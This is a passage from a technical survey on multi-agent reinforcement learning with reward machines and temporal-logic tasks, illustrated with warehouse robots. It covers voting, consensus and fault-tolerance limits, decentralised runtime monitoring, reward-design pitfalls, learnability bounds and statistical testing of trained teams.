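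In one of Eappen and colleagues' four tasks, each agent has to visit the goals in one of two rooms. Agents can choose different rooms without harming the team, so they do not need to vote. With 32 simulated cars, the method had a success rate of 88 per cent on this task, compared with 18 per cent for an optimisation-based planner. On a task with places to visit in a fixed order, the rates were 67 per cent for the method and 59 per cent for the planner. Eappen and colleagues cite DistSPECTRL but do not test it. They note that using their method for specifications with global coordination or synchronisation "would not be straightforward".

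*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) keeps the joint goals and has a central planner choose the branch. Its language includes the operator Sync[I, α, m], which holds if at least m of the agents in the set I satisfy condition α at the same time step. For the warehouse inspection, m is 3. Setting m to 2 would allow any two of the three robots to attend, which reach_gl cannot express directly because it assigns a target to every robot. The operator Async also requires at least m agents to satisfy the condition, but they can do so at different times.

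The planner breaks each part of the specification into short subtasks, each with something to reach and something to avoid. It then searches at random for a compatible order and assigns the subtasks to the agents. In the task with P and Q, it would pick one branch for the whole team before any agent moved. Each agent's policy receives only its local observation and current subtask, and the planner controls when the agent moves to the next subtask. An agent therefore can't vote for the wrong branch, but the team depends on the planner throughout the task.

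Guo and colleagues prove that any plan the planner returns satisfies the specification, and that if a suitable plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the search continues. Like DistSPECTRL's theorems, this does not guarantee that the trained policies will carry out the plan. In tests with three agents, the team fully satisfied 95 per cent of specifications that contained only individual tasks, and 91 per cent of those that also set an order between agents and required a certain number of them to meet a condition. On specifications with longer sequences of subtasks, the rates were 96 and 83 per cent.

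With ten agents, the planner found a plan in about nine seconds on average, while a single automaton for the whole task would have had more than 118,000 states. Guo and colleagues do not cite DistSPECTRL or compare their method with it. They regard the central planner as a limitation for larger teams and intend to look for a fully decentralised replacement.

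## When a vote can keep copies in agreement and when it cannot

In DistSPECTRL, the robots vote on which transition their copies of the monitor take. Any permitted transition will do, as long as every copy takes the same one. Other parts of a team's task need more than agreement. Whether robot 2 has collected its parcel is a fact, so three copies can agree about it and all be wrong. And if the inspection point lies in a busy aisle where no robot may wait, all three have to drive in at the same step. Each robot must then be certain that the others will come and know that they are equally certain.

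| Step in the task | What the robots need |
|---|---|
| Branch towards Q or Q′ | The same choice in every copy |
| Record parcel 2 | The true answer in every copy, even if it reaches some copies late |
| Enter the busy aisle together | Certainty, for each robot, that the others will enter at that step |

Meeting is easier if the robots can wait at the inspection point, as in the original warehouse, because no robot has to predict when the others will arrive.

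### Voting on a fact

Suppose all three robots can see robot 2's shelf, and each reads the event c2 correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three robots are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If a task needs 20 such votes, the probability that all of them are right is 0.972²⁰, or about 0.57, compared with 0.12 for a single reader making all 20 readings. At least one vote is therefore wrong in about 43 per cent of attempts. The copies still agree after a wrong vote because they all follow its result, so comparing them does not reveal the mistake.

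Voting reduces accuracy when each robot is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of three robots is right with probability 0.4, perhaps because a rack hides most of the shelf, the majority is right with probability 0.352. With eleven such robots, the probability falls to about 0.25.

### When only one robot can see the event

In the original warehouse, only robot 2 can see its shelf. If robots 1 and 3 truthfully vote "not seen", the majority rejects every real collection by two votes to one. If they instead voted "yes" to anything they could not rule out, the majority would accept c2 at every step, even with robot 2 at the other end of the building. Automatic "yes" votes work only under a unanimity rule like that of Neary and colleagues. A majority vote has to leave out the robots that cannot see the event.

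Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, build this distinction into the monitors themselves. Their method comes from runtime verification, the field that checks running systems against formal specifications. Each component of the system has its own monitor, which sees only that component's events. The monitor rewrites an LTL formula after every step, using the same progression technique that can turn a formula into a reward machine. When monitor i reaches an event p in the formula, it replaces p with

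- "true" if it observes p,
- "false" if it does not observe p, and p is one of the events it is able to observe,
- "p held one step ago" if p is an event that it cannot observe.

Suppose robot 1's monitor has to check whether c1 and c2 both occur at step 8. It detects c1, so only c2 remains to be checked. It sends robot 2's monitor the condition "c2 held one step ago". The message arrives at step 9, and robot 2's monitor checks the condition against its record of step 8.

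Bauer and Falcone prove that if any monitor reaches "true" or "false", the verdict is correct for the whole system. Whenever the events so far settle the formula, some monitor reaches the verdict, though possibly a few steps late. In their experiments, the monitors needed considerably fewer messages than sending every event to a central point would. The proof assumes a synchronous network in which every message arrives at the next step, and that no two monitors observe the same event. The collections c1, c2 and c3 satisfy the second condition, but the inspection m does not, so a designer would have to write m as three separate events, one for each robot's presence.

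A follow-up, *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014), extends the approach to regular languages, the languages that reward machines can express. It also lets events and messages between monitors occur at different rates.

### Majority or unanimity

If all three robots can see an event, the choice between a majority and a unanimous vote depends on whether missing a true event or accepting a false one does more harm. Suppose each robot detects a true event with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1, with errors independent across robots and steps. A majority vote accepts a true event with probability 0.972 and a false one with probability 0.028. For a unanimous vote, these probabilities are 0.729 and 0.001.

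Unanimity is a poor rule for events that last only one step, since it misses more than a quarter of them. If an event lasts longer, the robots can vote again at the next step. Three robots that stand at the inspection point until they all agree need 1.4 steps on average, and ten robots need 2.9. But the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. Over 20 steps in which nothing happens, the majority rule accepts a false event at least once with probability 0.43, and the unanimity rule with probability 0.02. One false acceptance can spoil the whole attempt, since most of the machines in earlier sections have no transition back to an earlier state.

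With an even number of voters, a majority rule also needs a way to break ties. When the robots vote on which branch to take, any fixed rule works, such as "the first option on the list wins", provided that every robot counts the same votes. When they vote on a fact, the tie-break affects the error rates. Two robots with the accuracy above disagree 18 per cent of the time. If a tie counts as "no", they accept 81 per cent of true events and 1 per cent of false ones. If it counts as "yes", they accept 99 per cent of true events and 19 per cent of false ones.

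These figures depend on the cameras making errors independently. Suppose that glare from a skylight makes all three cameras wrong together 10 per cent of the time, and that they are otherwise perfect. The majority is then right with probability 0.9, the same as each camera alone, so the vote gains nothing. If shared glare accounts for half of each camera's errors and the rest are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.942. Adding more cameras with the same weakness cannot raise this above 0.95.

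### Certainty that the others will act

So far, every vote has reached every robot. If messages can get lost, the hardest of the three requirements to meet is certainty about what the others will do. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe levels of group knowledge. At one level, someone knows a fact. At a higher level, everyone knows it, and above that, everyone knows that everyone knows it. A fact is common knowledge if this continues without end.

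A puzzle in their paper shows that the levels matter. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already know, and then asks whether either can prove that she herself is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each reasons that if she were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. Without the announcement, neither could work out that she was muddy, because neither would know that the other knew there was a muddy child.

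Two robots that must enter the aisle at the same step face the coordinated attack problem. In the original version, two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They communicate by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes to attack at dawn but cannot rely on B until B's reply arrives. B cannot rely on A until B knows that the reply arrived, which requires another message, and so on.

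To prove that no protocol works, suppose one does, and consider an attack that follows k + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the intended receiver must attack even if the message is lost, so k messages would have been enough. Repeating this argument removes every message, which is a contradiction because the generals do not attack without any messages.

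This result assumes that the generals have no plan to attack without communication, that any message may fail to arrive, and that the generals insist on certainty. If two robots agree in advance to enter the aisle at step 100 and have synchronised clocks, they need no messages. If they accept a small risk, repeating the message is enough. For example, if a link loses each message independently with probability 0.1, the probability of losing all three copies of a message is 0.001.

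The difficulty remains even if the robots can act at different times. Halpern and Moses prove that, under the same conditions, no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. So if the robots go to Q by default and switch to Q′ only after exchanging messages, no protocol can guarantee that they all switch or all stay. Over such a link, they can be certain of agreement only if the messages do not affect which branch they choose.

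Guaranteed delivery is not enough for common knowledge either if delivery can take arbitrarily long. Even a small uncertainty about the delivery time can prevent common knowledge. Suppose a message arrives either at once or exactly one second later, and it does not state when it was sent. The sender must wait one second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver does not know when that second began, so each further level of knowledge takes longer, and the two never reach common knowledge.

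A common clock solves this problem. Suppose every message arrives within three steps and robot 1 sends, "It is step 60; enter the aisle at step 65." By step 63, all the robots have the message, know that the others have it, and know that the others know this. The methods of Neary and colleagues and of Eappen and Jagannathan likewise rely on a shared step counter and on every vote arriving.

Recording that a parcel has been collected requires much less. Once robot 2 has collected its parcel, that fact stays true, so robot 2 can keep sending the message until its teammates confirm receipt. Their copies may be out of date for a while, but they catch up as long as a message eventually gets through and their machines can still use it.

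### One robot that may stop

A vote on a choice can fail even if every message arrives. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) prove in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision between two options if one participant may crash. In their model, every message arrives exactly once but may take any length of time. Participants have no synchronised clocks and cannot use timeouts, so they cannot tell a crashed participant from a slow one.

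For three robots, the argument starts with a list of possible sets of votes, running from "all for P" to "all for P′" and changing one robot's vote at a time. If a unanimous vote has to win, the result must change somewhere along the list, between two neighbouring sets that differ only in one robot's vote. If that robot crashes before it sends anything, the other two cannot distinguish the two cases, so they reach the same decision in both. Either result is therefore possible from at least one of these two starting points, and the timing of messages determines which one occurs.

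Fischer and colleagues show that messages can always be delivered in an order that keeps both results possible for a while longer, with every message still delivered eventually. Repeating this gives an endless run in which the robots never decide, even though none of them crashes. The robots cannot simply wait for all the votes, because one of them might crash.

The theorem shows that every protocol has such a run, not that the run is likely. According to the paper, practical systems can use timing assumptions, or random choices that lead to a decision with probability 1. The paper also gives a deterministic protocol that works if a majority of participants are running at the start and none crashes during the vote. With three robots, one whose battery was flat before the vote began would not block the other two, but one that failed during the vote could.

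### Waiting for everyone, or for ten steps

DistSPECTRL's copies wait until every copy has reached the synchronisation state. If robot 3 breaks down on the way, the other two copies wait until the attempt ends. For a joint inspection, the wait does no harm, because the team can't succeed without robot 3. But if the remaining work needs only two robots, the waiting rule makes the whole team fail when one robot breaks down.

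A timeout lets the other robots continue when a vote is missing, but it can leave their copies in disagreement. Suppose robot 1 votes for P, robots 2 and 3 vote for P′, ties go to P, and each robot counts the votes it has after ten steps. Robot 3's vote reaches robot 2 after four steps and robot 1 after twelve. Robot 2 counts two votes to one and chooses P′, while robot 1 counts one vote for each and chooses P. They disagree even though every robot worked correctly and every message arrived.

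The robots could instead wait to act until an option has two of the three votes. Since each robot votes once, P and P′ cannot both reach two, so the robots never act on different options. In the example, robot 1 would wait two more steps and then go to P′. But if robot 3 had crashed before voting, robots 1 and 2 would remain tied forever.

This compromise is unnecessary when message delays have a known limit. If every message arrives within five steps and the robots start the vote together, a ten-step timeout never cuts off a working robot. However, robot 3 might send its vote to robot 1 and crash before sending it to robot 2, so the two could count different votes. If at most one robot crashes, a second exchange in which each robot passes on the votes it has received prevents this.

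### Robots that send false messages

A faulty robot may also send false messages because of an attacker or corrupted memory. If up to f agents may do this and messages are unsigned, the other agents are guaranteed to reach agreement only if the team has at least 3f + 1 agents, or four when f = 1. This limit holds even if every message arrives on time.

Three robots are too few to guarantee agreement if one may lie. Robot 1 announces a branch, which honest robots should follow. Robot 2 hears "P" from robot 1, but robot 3 claims to have heard "P′". If robot 3 is lying, robot 2 must go to P. But if robot 1 told them different things, robot 3 is honest and, by the same reasoning, must go to P′. Robot 2 cannot tell these cases apart, so no rule works in both. With a fourth robot, the three that received the announcement can compare what they heard and follow the majority. If messages were signed,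 robots 2 and 3 could also expose robot 1 by showing each other its conflicting signed messages.

This bound applies to choices, whereas recovering facts depends on how many agents saw each event. In *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026) ask how many agents must witness each fact for all the working agents to recover the complete set. If up to t agents may crash, each fact needs t + 1 witnesses so that at least one survives to report it. If up to t may lie, each fact needs 2t + 1 witnesses.

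Suppose robots 1 and 2 can both see a shelf, and robot 3 cannot. Robot 1 reports that a parcel was collected from it, and robot 2 reports that none was. Either robot 2 is hiding a real collection or robot 1 has invented one. Robot 3 receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which robot is lying. With three witnesses and one liar, at least two witnesses report a real collection and at most one reports an invented one, so a majority vote gives the right answer. In the warehouse, each parcel has only one witness, which is too few to tolerate even one crash or one liar.

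The model assumes that no messages are lost and that agents know who sent each one, but it sets no limit on delays. Rodríguez and colleagues also state that agents cannot forge the states of the system they observe, for instance because the system signs its records. However, their lower bound for liars depends on agents reporting states that never occurred, so it applies only where the others cannot check such reports. If each shelf issued a signed receipt with its parcel, robots 1 and 3 could reject robot 2's report of a collection that never happened, but robot 2 could still hide a real one.

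When up to t robots may lie, an outsider who collects their verdicts, such as a warehouse manager, needs t + 1 robots to report the same verdict before trusting it, so that at least one of them is honest. The honest robots also need enough information to reach that verdict. For a rule such as "no two robots ever chose different branches", one conflicting pair proves a violation, but ruling out a violation requires a complete record.

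### More answers than yes and no

*Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) reviews several runtime verification results on how many different verdicts a group of monitors needs when some may crash. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers found properties that monitors cannot check if each may answer only "true" or "false". They assigned every property an alternation number k, which is roughly how often the correct answer can flip as more observations come in. For example, the answer to "is exactly one robot at the bench?" can go from no to yes and back to no. Monitors need at most k + 1 different verdicts, provided that the observed system does not change while they communicate.

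Bonakdarpour and colleagues allowed the system to change and showed that the monitors need at most 2k + 4 verdicts. However, the system has to wait for the monitors to finish after each change, so warehouse robots would have to stop after every event.

Without such a pause, extra verdicts don't always help. Castañeda and Rodríguez prove that when monitors may crash and nothing limits their delays, they can decide only properties that do not depend on the real-time order of events at different places. This holds however many verdicts they have and whatever the verdicts mean. A requirement that robot 1 collect before robot 2 would pose this problem if each robot saw only its own collection and they had no common clock. Timestamps make some of these properties checkable, but only in a weaker sense that allows a monitor to raise an alarm about a correct run if it can show another run in which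 the system fails.

### Events that never arrive

When no message arrives, a reward machine updates as if no event had occurred. Suppose robot 2 reports c when it collects its parcel and m when it goes for inspection, and robot 1 tracks both with the four-state machine for (¬m U c) ∧ F m. If the c message is lost, robot 1's copy reads m before c and enters the dead end, while robot 2's copy finishes. With the machine for F(c ∧ X F m), robot 1's copy stays in "empty" after reading m. If c then arrives late, the copy moves to "loaded" and can finish only after a second inspection, which may never happen.

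If a designer knows in advance which events might stop reaching an agent, extra information held by other agents can protect the task. In *Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems*, Karimadini and Lin (2011) study a task split among agents, one of which loses access to a shared event. For the task to survive this loss, the event must be passive, which roughly means that the agent only received it and did not supply it to others. At least one agent must still be able to make each decision about the order of two events or which of them should occur. The remaining local machines must also allow every permitted sequence of events and no forbidden one.

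Suppose robot 1 must make its collection (c1) before robot 2 makes its own (c2), and only robot 2's machine contains both events. If robot 2 stops receiving c1, no machine can enforce the order. If robot 1's machine also contains c2, then c2 is a shared event that requires robot 1's agreement, and the order is still enforced. This requires an extra message that the team does not need while everything works.

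More often, nobody knows whether a message is missing. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) consider a monitor that checks for violations involving several agents, such as all three robots being in a charging bay at once. If robots 1 and 3 report that they are in the bay and robot 2 sends nothing, either robot 2 is elsewhere or an attacker has blocked its report. If the monitor has to answer "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline, it must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer will be wrong in one of them. To avoid false answers and still meet its deadlines, it needs a third answer, "unknown".

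Numbering events reduces how often the monitor has to give that answer. If each robot numbers its events and event 5 arrives without event 4, then event 4 must have occurred. A copy of a reward machine could use the same rule to hold back m until the missing c arrives, which would prevent both errors above. A lost final message leaves no gap in the numbers, so each robot also has to report its highest number at regular intervals. If those reports stop too, the monitor can only flag a possible fault, and it needs an assumption about delays to decide when to do so.

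Kekatos and colleagues tested this on a simulated surveillance swarm of four platforms, with no faults, with a lost event and with a jammed platform. The runs contained nine violations. A central monitor without the extra checks wrongly reported three of them as "no violation", while the full method made no such errors. Removing the check for gaps caused one such error when an event was lost, and removing the check for silence caused two when a platform was jammed.

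The regular reports used 24 of the 364 bytes each platform sent in a time window. Without them, the monitor gave a false all-clear in 25 of 72 checks. With them, it gave none in 69 checks but returned "unknown" in 26. There were few scenarios, and some experiments simulated the network's timing. The method also assumes that agents do not falsify their own events.

A central program that collects events or votes can also fail. If it numbers them itself and then breaks down, the evidence that some are missing is lost too. In six simulated breakdowns, such losses stayed hidden for 22 time steps. This fell to 7 when the platforms assigned the numbers, and to zero when each verdict also stated the time up to which the monitor had a complete record, on average 4.3 steps in the past. The monitor could recover the missing events only if the platforms kept them until the final recipient, not just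 the central program, had confirmed their arrival.

The team also has to report changes in its membership. In another test, Kekatos and colleagues had a platform either leave the team or lose contact while still doing its job. A monitor that treated silence as a departure gave 24 false all-clears, and one that treated it as lost contact left unresolved 27 checks that it could have settled. When platforms reported their departures as numbered events, both problems disappeared. A waiting rule could use such a report to continue without robot 3 after someone takes it away for repair. A robot that breaks down suddenly cannot send a report, so its teammates still have to wait or rely on a timeout.

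## What a correct machine does not guarantee about the trained team

Suppose the warehouse's reward machine matches what the designer wants, every detector works, and all three copies stay in agreement. The robots may still leave parcels on the shelves, because the machine only keeps the record and pays the reward. The robots' movements come from the policies they have learned. Four claims about those policies are easy to confuse:

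- Some joint policy can complete the task.
- The reward ranks every run that completes the task above every run that does not.
- Training converges to the best joint policy.
- The trained team completes the task with a stated probability, such as 0.95.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, DistSPECTRL's first theorem shows that suitable monitor transitions exist, but not that any robot learns to choose them. If slipping wheels limit even the best policies to a success rate of 0.6, training can converge perfectly and the team will still fail four attempts in ten.

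### A reward can rank runs correctly and policies wrongly

Even with a discount, a task-completion machine ranks individual runs correctly, since a completed run earns more than 0 and any other run earns 0. But learners compare averages over many runs, and these can favour a policy that fails more often. Suppose a loaded robot can reach inspection by a short cut through the forklift lane or by a longer route. The short cut takes 10 steps and works in 90 per cent of attempts, but wrecks the robot in the rest. The long route takes 30 steps and always works. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the short cut is worth 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.54 and the long route 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, so the optimal policy takes the short cut and wrecks the robot in one attempt in ten, even though a safe route exists.

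Raising γ to 0.995 narrowly reverses the order, but if the long way takes 300 steps, the short cut wins again. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that there is a small environment in which, for every reward machine and every discount factor below 1, some transition probabilities make the highest-earning policy differ from the one most likely to reach the goal. A designer who doesn't know how often the wheels slip therefore can't choose a safe discount factor in advance.

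Averaging the reward over an endless run, instead of discounting it, works for tasks in which a robot must reach or avoid something. It fails for G F m, which requires the robot to keep returning for inspection forever. The average depends on how often the robot returns, but the formula is satisfied however rarely it returns, as long as it never stops. Alur and colleagues show that no single reward machine that reads only events can rank policies correctly for this formula in every environment.

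A time limit removes the difficulty. If every attempt ends after 1,000 steps and γ is 1, the expected reward from a task-completion machine is exactly the probability of finishing in time. But the best policy may then need to know how many steps remain. With 12 steps left, the robot should take the short cut because the long way can no longer succeed, and a policy that depends only on the cell and the machine state cannot make that switch.

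### A change of one in a million

Suppose a robot must stay out of the forklift lane forever, a requirement written G ¬lane. It can wait on a ramp, where at each step it stays put with probability p and otherwise rolls into the lane. Or it can drive toward a level bay, which it reaches with probability 0.9; otherwise it ends up in the lane. Once in the bay, it never enters the lane.

If p is 1, waiting on the ramp never fails and is the best policy. Lowering p by one in a million, to 0.999999, makes the bay the best choice, because the robot is then certain to roll into the lane eventually and waiting has a success probability of 0. In a similar example from Alur and colleagues, two probabilities change by an arbitrarily small amount, and the policy that is best after the change has a success probability of 0 before it.

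With a limit of 1,000 steps, waiting on the ramp with p = 0.999999 is safe with probability 0.999, so it is still better than the bay. Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose the robot earns a reward for each safe step, scaled so that permanent safety is worth 1. With γ = 0.99, waiting on the ramp is worth 0.9999 and the bay 0.9. In both cases, a small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small error in a policy's value.

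Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of G ¬lane into a discounted reward is guaranteed to keep this stability if each step of the translated problem uses at most a fixed number of real steps. A policy that is nearly optimal for the reward may not be nearly optimal for the original requirement.

### No number of steps is always enough

A learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from experience, so this sensitivity limits what can be guaranteed about its policy. The usual standard is a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee. After a number of steps fixed in advance, the learner must have, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best. The number of steps may depend on ε, δ, the task, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

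*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. "Collect the parcel within 100 steps" meets this condition. F m does not, because a robot that has not reached the inspection point after a million steps might still do so. G ¬lane also fails, because a robot that has avoided the lane for a million steps might still enter it.

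Their argument starts with two environments that a learner can hardly tell apart. In warehouse terms, a robot stands at a gate with two levers. In one warehouse, each pull of the left lever opens the gate with probability p, and each pull of the right lever jams it forever with probability p. In the other warehouse, the levers' effects are swapped. Most pulls do nothing. The task is to get through the gate eventually, and a robot that knows the right lever succeeds with certainty.

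Until the gate opens or jams, the robot has no information about which warehouse it is in and can only guess. The probability of seeing either outcome within N pulls is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, even if the robot can restart whenever it likes. Yang and colleagues derive from this that the learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

pulls. For δ = 0.1, that is at least 161 pulls if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as one likes, no fixed N works for every warehouse. The proof then extends this bound to every other formula that no fixed number of steps can settle. Each of these has a trace whose verdict later events can always overturn, and Yang and colleagues build a similar pair of environments around that trace.

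A time limit helps here too. If the robot has only 1,000 pulls and p is one in a million, even the right lever opens the gate in only 0.1 per cent of attempts. Guessing wrong therefore barely reduces the expected reward, and the learner's policy is still within ε of the best.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of steps needed for a 90 per cent chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. Some prior knowledge would restore the guarantee, such as a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities or a list of the possible transitions. With that list, the agent could identify the right lever before pulling any.

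Yang and colleagues classify SPECTRL as a language to which this result does not apply, so some algorithm can learn its tasks with a PAC guarantee in environments with finitely many states. That guarantee does not extend to the random search that Jothimurugan and colleagues used to train their policies.

All these limits already apply to one agent that sees the complete state. Teams inherit them and have further problems of their own.

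### Small machines do not make the team's problem easy

Dec-POMDPs remain hard in the worst case even when the task has a small finite-state record, because the hardness proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses such a record.

In their construction, the environment picks two squares of an n × n grid at random, generating their coordinates one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 observes only the coordinates of the first square and agent 2 only those of the second. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the tiles break the rules about which tiles may lie next to each other, or if the agents give the same square different tiles. The team can be sure of never losing a point only if both agents have learned the same complete and valid tiling of the grid.

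The environment's state combines six small automata, which record facts such as whether the two squares are adjacent. The task is hard because of what the agents have to remember, not because the task's record is large. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the environment needs only 40 steps to pick the squares, but each agent's policy must contain more than a million tile choices.

Local reward machines avoid this by limiting the agents' memory. A warehouse robot that knows only its cell and its local machine state has 300 choices to make. For a team of three, a computer can calculate the success probability of any proposed set of choices in time polynomial in the number of joint states. The search for the best deterministic team of this kind is therefore in NP. But the best team with so little memory may do worse than one that uses complete histories.

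Communication can also help. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes complexity increasing in two stages. Partial observability takes a problem from polynomial time to the class PSPACE, and decentralisation takes it on to nondeterministic exponential time. A channel that makes all observations public removes the second increase. In the warehouse it also removes the first, because the robots' combined observations reveal all three positions. The problem then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with nine million augmented states.

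*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* reports, however, that adding communication does not change the worst-case complexity of any class it studies. The two findings seem compatible, because agents that merely have the option of sending messages must still work out what to send and when. The paper also identifies some goal-oriented classes that algorithms can solve optimally in polynomial time.

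The hardness results also concern only the search for the best joint policy, and a team can be reliable without being optimal.

### Convergence when every agent sees everything

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021) prove convergence for agents that learn at the same time. Their algorithm, ALMANAC, takes several weighted LTL formulas and tries to maximise the weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying them. It turns each formula into a Büchi automaton, in which a successful run keeps returning to marked states.

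ALMANAC gives a reward of 1 at each marked state and applies the discount only there. Steps between marked states do not reduce the return, so the robot no longer gains by taking the dangerous short cut instead of the long way round. ALMANAC uses a second value function, which does take time into account, to choose between policies that are equally likely to succeed.

The discount must still be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. A run that passes through ten marked states and then fails earns 65 per cent of the full value with a discount of 0.9, but under 10 per cent with 0.99. The task "collect, then inspect" avoids this problem because a completed run stays in a marked state forever and a failed run never reaches one.

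Hammond and colleagues prove that ALMANAC converges to a locally or globally optimal joint policy, depending on whether the agents use what they call local or global policies. In a locally optimal joint policy, no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy. A team can therefore settle on the worse of two meeting points. If a meeting succeeds with probability 0.9 at Q and 0.5 at Q′, and two robots both go to Q′, neither gains by switching to Q alone.

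The proof also requires that the team can get from any augmented state to any other under every policy. A task-completion machine has no transition out of its final state, so it meets this condition only if a new attempt starts whenever one ends. More importantly for the warehouse, every agent's policy depends on the complete environment state and the states of all the automata. The theorem therefore covers agents that learn together, but not agents that see only part of the environment. For it to apply, the robots would have to broadcast their positions at every step.

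### Convergence with information from nearby agents

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines*, make the opposite compromise. Their agents form a network in which only direct neighbours affect each other's movement. Each agent has its own reward machine, and its policy depends only on its own state and machine state, so the agents do not need to communicate after training. During training, agent i's value estimate also uses the states, machine states and actions of all agents within κ links of it.

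The error from ignoring more distant agents is at most λρ^(κ+1). If rewards lie between 0 and R̄, one can take λ = R̄/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ. The reason is that influence travels one link per step. An agent κ + 1 links away can't affect agent i's reward for the next κ steps, and everything agent i can earn after that is worth at most

R̄γ^(κ+1) + R̄γ^(κ+2) + … = R̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

This bound falls slowly as κ grows. With R̄ = 1 and γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10, and the bound is 9 for κ = 0 and 8.1 for κ = 1. It drops below 1 only at κ = 21, but in a network of 20 agents, no two are more than 19 links apart. The theorem therefore gives no strong reason to expect good results from a small neighbourhood.

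The experiments were more encouraging. In one, six delivery drones collected packages from two warehouses on a 20-cell grid. The drones with κ = 0 learned fastest, came close to the optimal reward and did better than those with κ = 1 or 2. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra information at higher κ made the value tables too large to learn well.

In the other experiment, each of Italy's 20 regions chose its own restrictions during a simulated four weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The reward machines discouraged two consecutive weeks of overloaded hospitals and two consecutive weeks of lockdown. Using information from direct neighbours (κ = 1) raised the discounted reward by 218 per cent over κ = 0, and going one link further added only 4 per cent. With κ = 1, the total reward was 119 per cent higher than under a fixed rule that locked a region down when its hospitals filled up, but that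 rule was not designed for this reward, which penalises long lockdowns. These percentage gains also do not show how often the regions met their goals.

The convergence theorem guarantees only that training gets within an error proportional to ρ^(κ+1) of a stationary point, where small changes to the policies no longer help. Such a point can be a poor one, like the meeting at Q′. The theorem also doesn't cover the warehouse's inspection, because each agent's reward in the theorem depends only on its own state, action and machine state. An event such as m depends on where all three robots are, so no agent's machine can read it.

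### Neural networks and teammates that keep changing

Hammond and colleagues' proof allows neural networks for the policies, with an error term that disappears if the networks are flexible enough, but it requires the value estimates to be weighted sums of fixed features. Hu and colleagues used networks for both policies and values in the pandemic experiment, but their convergence theorem is for the version with tables. Most practical teams also use networks for both, so neither proof covers them.

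Simultaneous learning can fail even with perfect value estimates. Suppose two robots earn a reward only if they meet, and robot 1 goes to Q while robot 2 goes to Q′. Each sees that it would have earned the reward at the other place and switches. They miss each other again, and will swap places forever if they keep updating this way. ALMANAC reduces this risk by updating its value estimates much faster than its policies, so each agent learns the value of its actions while its teammates' behaviour is nearly fixed. Training each agent alone with simulated teammates avoids the problem, but does not show how well the real team will work together.

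### Testing the finished team

Whatever the training method, a designer can freeze the policies and measure how often the team succeeds. If the transition probabilities are known, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the team's probability of success. Hammond and colleagues compared ALMANAC's results with values from one such program, PRISM. The calculation involves up to nine million augmented states for three warehouse robots and about 10²³ for ten, which is far too many to list.

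Sampling avoids this growth because the number of test attempts needed does not depend on how many robots there are, how many states they can reach, or whether they use neural networks. If a team completes all of n independent test attempts, its true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/n), with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate of at least 99 per cent therefore takes 299 attempts without a failure, and showing at least 99.9 per cent takes 2,995. If some attempts fail, about 18,450 attempts are enough to estimate any success rate to within one percentage point with the same confidence.

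This does not contradict the result by Yang and colleagues, because the test measures one fixed team within a time limit. It does not show whether a better team exists, and it provides little evidence about requirements without a time limit. For example, the robot on the ramp with p = 0.999999 is certain to roll into the lane eventually, but it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million test steps without doing so.

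Klukas and Neary's 2026 contract method already tests agents during training. The 50 successes in 50 final attempts support a success rate of at least 94 per cent for any one of their trained teams, by the formula above.

The test attempts must also resemble the team's real work. A simulator with too little wheel slip, for example, gives a precise estimate of a success rate that differs from the real one. Any mistake in the labelling function also carries over into the test.

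Choosing a team by its test results makes those results weaker evidence of its success rate. Suppose a designer saves 20 versions during training, each with a true success rate of 97 per cent, and tests each in 128 attempts. A single version has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in all 128, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about a third, if the tests are independent. The designer would wrongly conclude that this version succeeds at least 97.7 per cent of the time. Testing the chosen version again in new attempts avoids this mistake.
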